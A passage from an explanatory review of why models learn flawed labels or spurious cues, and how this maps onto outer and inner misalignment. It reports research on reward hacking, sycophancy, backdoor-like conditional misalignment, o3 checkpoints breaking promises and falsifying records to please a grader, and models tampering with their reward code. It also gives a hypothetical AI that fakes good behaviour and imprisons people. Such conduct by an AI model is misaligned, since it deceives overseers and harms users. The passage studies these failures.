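A reward model's reliance on a cue does more damage once a language model is trained to maximize the reward model's scores. Suppose longer answers in the rated pairs tend to be better because they contain more information. A language model rewarded for length can add words without adding information, and its answers then no longer resemble the ones people rated. The pneumonia classifier's cue failed only when the classifier was used at a new hospital, but here the training process changes the distribution of answers.

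Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They use "causal confusion" to mean relying on features that correlate with the preferred behaviour but don't cause it to be preferred. They found that irrelevant features in the data, random errors in the stated preferences and incomplete information about the situation could all make it worse. Systems trained on the resulting rewards moved away from the situations in the preference data and got high predicted rewards but low true ones. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) later named this form of causal confusion "reward confusion".

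### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

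This account mainly describes a flawed label. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so OpenAI was not aiming for whatever users enjoyed. A model that perfectly predicted every thumbs-up would still have learned to please people at the expense of what OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's tests had the same weakness as a test set with flawed labels. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the model, and their clicks, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. In an earlier statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

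A spurious cue may also have contributed. OpenAI has not published figures comparing how much users liked flattery with how much its reward signals favoured it, so outsiders cannot check whether training exaggerated users' preference for it. The company also called its explanation an early assessment and suspected that several changes together caused the problem.

### Do models learn the errors in their labels?

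Raters' errors tend to cancel out only if they are random. If raters choose the wrong answer to 20 per cent of questions at random, the most common label among similar questions is still right. If they are wrong only when a user has stated a mistaken belief, the most common label for those questions is wrong, and training on more data increases the model's confidence in it.

Models trained on imperfect labels sometimes do better than their labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They used small language models in place of fallible human supervisors. A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. A larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained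 the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But on the task closest to training on human feedback, predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of it.

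Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs from earlier training on text, so even poor labels can indicate which task to perform. The students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the two sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. On the preference task, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. The researchers expect that with unlimited data a student would imitate its supervisor completely.

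Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a term to the training objective to reinforce the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, also reduced copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

In preliminary experiments, errors that were harder to imitate did less harm. This is a reason for caution about human raters because, as Burns and colleagues point out, future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which may make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's. Raters' liking for flattery seems particularly easy to predict.

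*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) extended the experiment to both kinds of feedback that developers commonly use. A model first learns from demonstrations, which are example answers, and then from comparisons between its own answers. To make both unreliable, the researchers had small models supply them for tasks in mathematics, database programming and safe instruction-following. They note that errors in such settings tend to be systematic, arising from faulty reasoning or social biases, so methods designed for random label errors may not work.

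Models trained on the unreliable demonstrations again did better than their supervisors, but much worse than models trained on correct ones. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then added little or nothing. DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and penalises moving too far from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model exploited errors in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the model could not change enough to unlearn the mistakes it had learned from the demonstrations. DPO worked when the researchers supplied correct comparisons.

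Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the other half, so that it has not memorised the existing answers.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to choose between each old answer and the new one, and replace up to 15 per cent of the old answers per round.
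4. Train a fresh model on the revised data, and repeat.

This method improved on DPO in all four of the researchers' simulated settings. It also did better when people took the supervisor's place, with one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. For example, one person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another person replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. Replacing answers without comparing them first made the models worse.

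The method requires the supervisor to choose the better answer more than half the time. Hurried people may well do this when one answer is plainly wrong. But if they consistently prefer flattery, the same procedure would fill the demonstrations with flattering answers.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The trained model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

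The safe recipes did not cancel out the poisonous ones. The model learned to give harmful answers when a question involved the sea, even if the question had nothing to do with cooking. Both failures are present here, because the fish recipes were bad labels and the sea became a spurious cue.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In all these experiments, a model learns whatever pattern its labels contain. A model that knows it is in training could also work out what the grader scores highly and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests.

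Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while its leadership wants double ones. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If R is the share of programs written with single quotation marks, the measure is

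gap = R(grader wants single, leadership double) − R(grader wants double, leadership single).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents have to present the grader's taste as conflicting with other people's, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that everyone else shared it. Following the grader could then be an honest attempt to help. Most of the results use a version of this measure based on log-odds, which can still register a change when R is close to 0 or 1.

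Researchers first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a stage of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training continued, though the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

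Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty as the behavior being tested. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

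| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar result. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

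The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after reading about the grader, without being rewarded for the change. A model that had passively fitted a bad label and absorbed a habit of breaking promises would have kept the habit until new training removed it. In effect, o3 had learned to predict the label Y and act accordingly, so its behaviour would change whenever the label did.

Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to the pneumonia classifier's reliance on the hospital, since in both cases the outputs are right for the wrong reason. The usual remedy for a spurious cue, adding examples where the cue and the label disagree, is unavailable for reward-seeking because grader approval is both the cue and the label. More varied training might even favour reward-seeking, because seeking the grader's approval earns reward in every training environment. Better labels would remove the cases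 in which training rewards satisfying the grader over doing what the developers want. They would not reveal how the model behaves when its input suggests that nobody is grading.

The results apply to unfinished versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released, and come from a limited set of tests, mostly coding tasks. The researchers also cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents made the grader more persuasive. They considered other explanations for the rise during training, such as later versions absorbing documents better, but found none adequate.

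### Changing the instructions and keeping the labels

When better labels are too expensive, developers can try to change what a model learns from the bad ones. One way is to ask the model for the bad behaviour during training. Two groups developed this method independently and published it under the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025).

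Suppose a training example asks for a program that adds two numbers and includes a test with the numbers 2 and 3. The example solution cheats by always returning 5. This label is wrong for the request, but it would be correct if the request were for a program that only has to pass this test. Inoculation prompting adds such an instruction to the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues describe this as changing the instructions to match the training signal instead of the reverse.

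They trained a small model only on cheating solutions of this kind. With the added instruction, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, presumably because the cheating solutions still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

The technique also worked against a spurious cue. The researchers selected restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one, then tested models on reviews with the opposite pattern. With an instruction that reviews about ambience have higher ratings, the models regained most of the accuracy they had lost because of the cue.

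In a third experiment, on sycophancy, the model learned to praise and confirm users' proposed solutions to arithmetic problems. Every proposed solution in the training data was correct, so confirming it was right, and the labels were not flawed in the way that raters' preferences are. Agreement became a shortcut that failed when a user was wrong. Telling the model during training to behave as if the solution was correct reduced the problem, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

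Tan and colleagues propose that the technique works because an instruction that already makes a behaviour likely makes the training example less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English and still often used capitals. Wichers and colleagues' results fit this account, since instructions that more strongly produced a behaviour before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it.

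Developers have to know which behaviour to ask for, so the method is little use against a flaw that nobody has noticed. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the method becomes less effective with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. They tested it only by training models on example answers, but Anthropic has since used it in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model still learned to cheat on its tasks, but the cheating no longer led to serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

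The unwanted behaviour may also persist and reappear under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a question used a particular format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to at most 1 per cent in seven of ten models. But when the prompt included that instruction after training, the rate was close to 100 per cent. It was also substantial when the prompt told the models never to adopt unexpected characters. The instruction meant to contain the behaviour had become a cue for it, and the models responded partly to its wording, not just its meaning.

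Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that uses an invented word as the instruction, and every prompt containing a related cue increased misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produces. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts, so a developer reading through prompts could easily miss a dangerous one.

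Training a model on its own answers appears to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them, a method called inoculation. When the instruction was included again after training, 21.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way. The researchers still consider inoculation worthwhile because it reduces misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, provided that developers do not take good behaviour on those prompts as proof that the misbehaviour is gone.

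## Which conclusions about alignment go wrong when the two are conflated?

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, have their own standard examples of the two failures, both from video games. The developers rewarded the wrong thing in one example, while in the other they rewarded the right thing but the system learned something else.

### A boat race and a coin

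CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress towards the finish. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers trained an agent to earn points, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

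In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

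To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right, not to reach the wall. The training method also used a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and did not change significantly when a coin was visible. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

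The table compares the games with the two medical cases.

| System | Training signal | Performance in use, judged by that signal | Would perfect performance have satisfied the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health algorithm | Flawed | Good | No |
| CoastRunners agent | Flawed | Good | No |
| Pneumonia classifier | Broadly right | Worse than in testing | Yes |
| CoinRun agent | Right | Poor | Yes |

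Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. A system with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and scores highly, whereas one with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. DeepMind (2020) notes that the points in CoastRunners made going in circles the optimal strategy, so a better learning algorithm would not have produced a better racer.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a classifier's reliance on unreliable features. But an agent whose goal misgeneralizes keeps its skills and uses them for the wrong purpose, as the CoinRun agent did. The researchers distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider a capable agent with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because it can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent agent would reach by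 accident.

### Outer and inner misalignment

The usual names for the two problems come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). *Outer alignment* means matching the training objective to the programmers' intended goal. *Inner alignment* means matching the trained model's own goal to the training objective. The paper defines inner alignment only for "mesa-optimizers", trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal.

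Many people now use the terms more loosely, calling CoastRunners an example of outer misalignment (reward misspecification) and CoinRun an example of inner misalignment (goal misgeneralization). Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so CoinRun fits only the looser definition of inner misalignment.

Flawed labels correspond fairly well to outer misalignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses predictive policing as an example. The police want to reduce crime, but a model trained on arrests sends more police to areas that are already heavily policed, which leads to more arrests there.

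Spurious cues match inner misalignment less closely, because a classifier has no obvious goal of its own. A commenter on the essay *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) doubts that the terms help describe a model that is meant to detect tanks but learns to tell sunny from cloudy weather.

The classification can also depend on the model being examined. Suppose a reward model prefers long answers more strongly than its raters do. The reward model relies on a spurious cue, but the language model trained on its scores has a flawed reward. DeepMind classifies the flawed reward as misspecification, even when it results from the reward model's poor generalization.

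*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system. In earlier research described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), models were trained in environments that rewarded minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. They had learned to flatter from the flawed reward, and they generalized from flattery to tampering.

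### Is the distinction sound?

John Wentworth argues that most supposed inner failures are really outer ones. His essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* starts from the policy that earns the most reward in training,

π\* = argmax over π of E[total reward under π],

where a policy π is a rule for choosing actions and the average E covers the training situations. He takes outer alignment to mean that π\* does what the designers want. Now suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in use. If that policy is optimal in training, the objective gives full marks to a bad policy, so outer alignment has failed. If it isn't optimal, training has failed to find the best policy. With full optimization, then, an inner failure cannot occur without an outer one.

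By this argument, CoinRun's objective is at fault, because running to the end of the level always collected the coin in training. Wentworth applies the same reasoning to a model that behaves well only during training. If deception earns the maximum reward in training, the objective is at fault for not ruling it out.

Richard Ngo and Evan Hubinger replied that Wentworth was treating robustness as part of the objective. Training can never include everything a system will encounter, so on Wentworth's definition almost every failure in deployment would count as outer misalignment. Hubinger had meant the average in the formula to cover all situations, not just those in training. On that reading, CoinRun's reward is sound, because the best policy across all possible levels collects the coin wherever it is.

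Wentworth later added an update tracing the disagreement to these definitions, and restated his argument in the others' terms:

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment.

He still thought the names were misleading but accepted the division as reasonable. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the training data belong to the objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) includes them by defining the training proxy as both a loss function and a data distribution. This definition does no harm if developers remember that correcting the loss function will not fix unrepresentative data, and vice versa.

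Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that specialists apply the terms inconsistently. He quizzed at least ten full-time alignment researchers about an AI that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). During training, human programmers reward it for useful changes and always judge usefulness correctly. After deployment, it imprisons people and forces them to approve useless changes all day.

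A majority called this outer misalignment. In another version of the story, the AI had noticed that it was in training and had written useful code only to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. The second story only adds a detail to the first, so the first cannot clearly be an outer failure if the second is clearly an inner one. The researchers changed their minds fairly quickly when they discussed it, so their answers may reflect first impressions more than considered views.

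Shah considers three ways of sorting failures. One compares the objective the designers had in mind with the one they built into the system and the one its behaviour reveals. This comparison does not settle the quiz, because the built-in objective could be either "write changes that programmers find useful" or "get programmers to approve changes". The two differ only in situations that never arose in training, and rewards for such situations have no effect on the trained system. For example, if a designer mistakenly assigns 100 points for walking on lava, but no training map contains lava, correcting the mistake produces the same agent.

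Another approach classifies failures only by the feedback the system actually received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still generalized badly. Shah sees a practical advantage in this because the classification suggests a remedy. Developers can address an outer failure by fixing the feedback, and an inner one by varying the training data or otherwise changing how the system generalizes. Both versions of the quiz are then inner failures, since the programmers made no mistakes in training. That classification changes if good feedback must also penalize useful code written for bad reasons.

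The remaining approach asks whether incorrect rewards or the learning method's inductive biases were the main cause, but often there is no single main cause. Shah concludes that people should stop trying to assign every failure to one category and instead discuss the quality of the feedback and the range of the data, though he accepts CoastRunners and CoinRun as clear examples. The feedback test also works well for the medical cases, since the health algorithm's labels were bad feedback, while the pneumonia classifier had good labels from too few sources.

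In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Ngo offers three framings, plus an intermediate one between the first two. The simplest applies to a system that behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one. But when the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to apply the original reward function to it. The intermediate framing is therefore based on how much one would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour.

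In his second framing, which concerns goals represented inside the system, a bad goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. The third framing covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If new feedback easily changes such a system's goals, poor feedback during deployment is the main cause of a bad outcome. If its goals are hard to change, the cause is earlier rewards or the system's inductive biases.

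In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to using the distinction as a strategy for building safe AI. The strategy is to write an objective that a very capable system could safely maximize, then make the system care about nothing else. Suppose people want a system to make diamonds and train it to care about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds each plan will produce. The system will then look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95 per cent confident that such objectives will always have errors to exploit, because the range of possible plans is so large.

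He would rather train the system to care about diamonds directly. In his view, a reward is a tool for shaping what a system learns and need not describe the final goal, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. If he is right, an agent can turn out well despite an imperfect reward. But his alternative depends on predicting how particular rewards will shape a system, which nobody can yet do reliably. It also offers little reassurance about the health algorithm, whose output is an estimate of its label, so any flaw in the label carries over into the scores.

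### What the medical cases are evidence of

Few alignment texts seem to use either medical case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses the health algorithm, and Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to the pneumonia classifier's use of hospital cues. Apart from the overview's use of the word "gaming", neither text contains the mistaken conclusions discussed here. A reader could draw them, but there is no reason to attribute them to particular researchers.

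The health algorithm learned to predict cost, as intended, so it would be a mistake to cite it, as one could cite CoinRun, as evidence that models learn something other than what their developers train them on. Obermeyer explains in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* that it "saw very accurately that Black patients cost less". Someone who misread the case might recommend searching the model's internals for a hidden goal, but the search would probably find a good cost predictor, which the developers could have learned from their own specification.

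*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) avoids this mistake in a similar case, suggesting that Amazon's hiring tool could be an example of misspecification. That category is correct if the company's past hiring decisions were biased.

The opposite mistake would be to cite the hospital marker as evidence of a bad objective. When Zech and colleagues balanced the training set, the gap between hospitals almost disappeared, even though the labelling rules stayed the same. CoinRun is even clearer evidence that a model can fail this way without a bad objective, because its reward was exactly right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it under the same reward.

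In the earlier example of two hospitals, developers who wanted to break the marker's link to pneumonia by changing labels would have to falsify at least 600 of the 2,000 to make pneumonia equally common in both hospitals' records. One could still call the objective bad under Wentworth's original definition, which counts the choice of training data as part of the objective. But a developer who hears "bad objective" may spend money relabelling X-rays that already have the right labels.

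### Would more capability or more data fix both?

More data can fix reliance on a spurious cue if the new examples break the link between the cue and the label. Adding examples that preserve the link does not help, even if they vary in other ways. A program generated CoinRun's levels, so the agent trained on many different layouts. It learned to run and jump well in unfamiliar levels, but nothing in training required it to look for the coin until the coin's position varied too.

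When a label is flawed, extra data mainly help the model learn the flaw more precisely. In the census experiment by Li and colleagues, collecting more labels widened the gap between men and women as measured by the simulated target. Adding inputs can have a similar effect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a designer who decides which patient attributes to reveal to an AI that predicts the need for treatment. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful, so the best amount to reveal depends on how much the designer trusts the AI.

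Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the classic experiments on capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes, and measured both the flawed reward and the true one. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became larger, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the agents passed a certain size. The table gives one case from each task.

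| Task | True reward | Reward used in training | Effect of larger models on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes and smooth driving | High average speed in place of short commutes | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 policy | Health, economic and political costs | Health and economic costs only | Sudden fall |
| Insulin dosing | Low cost of treatment | Low risk to health | Fall, but not a sudden one |
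| Flying a plane in the game Riverraid | Game score | Surviving while shooting as little as possible | No fall |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars trying to join a motorway. Smaller models merged, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the people in those cars stuck. Riverraid is an exception because the larger agents flew better and survived longer, which also earned points. With another flawed reward in the same game, increasing model size did no harm, but longer training eventually did.

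Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even when larger agents did worse on the true reward. A correlation measured before training is therefore weak evidence that a flawed reward is safe to use, as it was with cost and illness. They also tested detectors that tried to identify bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

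These were small agents in simulations, so they provide stronger evidence that greater capability can worsen the effects of a flawed reward than evidence of how often this happens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. It also shows that better outcomes are possible under weaker assumptions. The theory fits an agent that can keep changing the world better than it fits a cost predictor, which cannot improve further on its objective once its predictions are accurate.

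In one test environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), language models visibly exploited a flawed evaluator only above a certain size. By that size, they also showed a measurable understanding of the evaluator when probed directly. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen that understanding, while safety training partly kept them from acting on it. Good behaviour therefore didn't prove that a model was unable to cheat. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, o3's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training.

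*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each had to choose between a good answer and one designed to exploit its weaknesses. Their average accuracy ranged from 68 to 84 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On one kind of manipulated answer, one model chose correctly only 21 per cent of the time. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of manipulation. The models came from different families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it does show that size alone is not enough to fix the problem.

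The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risks grow directly with capability. *Alignment via Generalization* says, more cautiously, that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the real objective. This claim is easier to reconcile with the results of Burns and colleagues, whose larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. A capable model may recognize what its trainers meant despite their errors, or it may exploit those errors, depending on the kind of error and what the training rewards.

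Greater capability doesn't reliably solve the problem of spurious cues either. In Shaib and colleagues' study of grammatical patterns, the largest model had the largest drop in accuracy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the result it rates highest. Better predictions make the agent more competent in new situations, but they also make it more effective at bringing about the wrong results if it has learned to rate those highly.

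### Robustness scores and label quality

Better scores on a robustness benchmark show progress against spurious cues, but a reader could mistake them for evidence that the labels have improved too. A model can score perfectly on a flawed label, as the cost predictor described earlier did.

Similarly, if developers trained the CoastRunners agent on hundreds of courses with the targets in different places, it would probably become good at finding high-scoring clusters of targets on new courses. Its score would hold up well under changed conditions, but it still might not finish a race.

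Improving robustness can even move a model further from the intended target. In the cost example, the crude model's error partly offset the flaw in its label, and a model that predicted the label more accurately would lose that benefit.

Scores such as *HARVE*'s have the same limitation. They measure how often a reward model prefers the answer that the benchmark treats as good. A higher score is real progress if those answers are better, but the score cannot establish that they are, so the answers need a separate check.

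### Is a predictor gaming its score?

"Specification gaming" means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Victoria Krakovna writes in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) that the term refers to "behaviors that are clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The CoastRunners agent fits this description because it found a trick its designers had not foreseen.

The health algorithm's developers trained it to predict cost, and it did so without exploiting a loophole. It could not raise its accuracy by changing what patients spent, so it had no equivalent of circling in the lagoon. Predictions can affect later data if people act on them, as in predictive policing, but fitting a model to past records does not select predictions for that effect.

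It is less clear whether the pneumonia classifier was gaming its test. It did well on the internal test by using information about the hospital, which resembles cheating on an exam. Krakovna's list includes a comparable case, reproduced by Boing Boing, in which a classifier learned that skin lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. If gaming covers any unintended way of scoring well in training, both classifiers qualify. But neither classifier searched for a loophole in the scoring while it was in use, and the pneumonia classifier's score fell at a new hospital. Calling this gaming obscures the fact that an ordinary statistical method will use any pattern that helps it fit the data.

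*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the health algorithm under "proxy gaming", beside CoastRunners. It correctly explains why cost was a poor indicator of health, but it describes recent costs as "one factor that the algorithm used", which is true of the inputs but leaves out that future cost was the label. A reader might conclude that removing past costs from the inputs would solve the problem. That can help, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found, but the model would still predict cost.

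The overview also says that the systems in its examples "end up exploiting" their proxies, and it cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. This fits the boat better than the health algorithm. The boat's points stopped reflecting good racing once an agent pursued them, but equally ill Black and White patients already had different costs before anyone trained a model to predict them, so pressure from the algorithm did not cause the flaw in the label.
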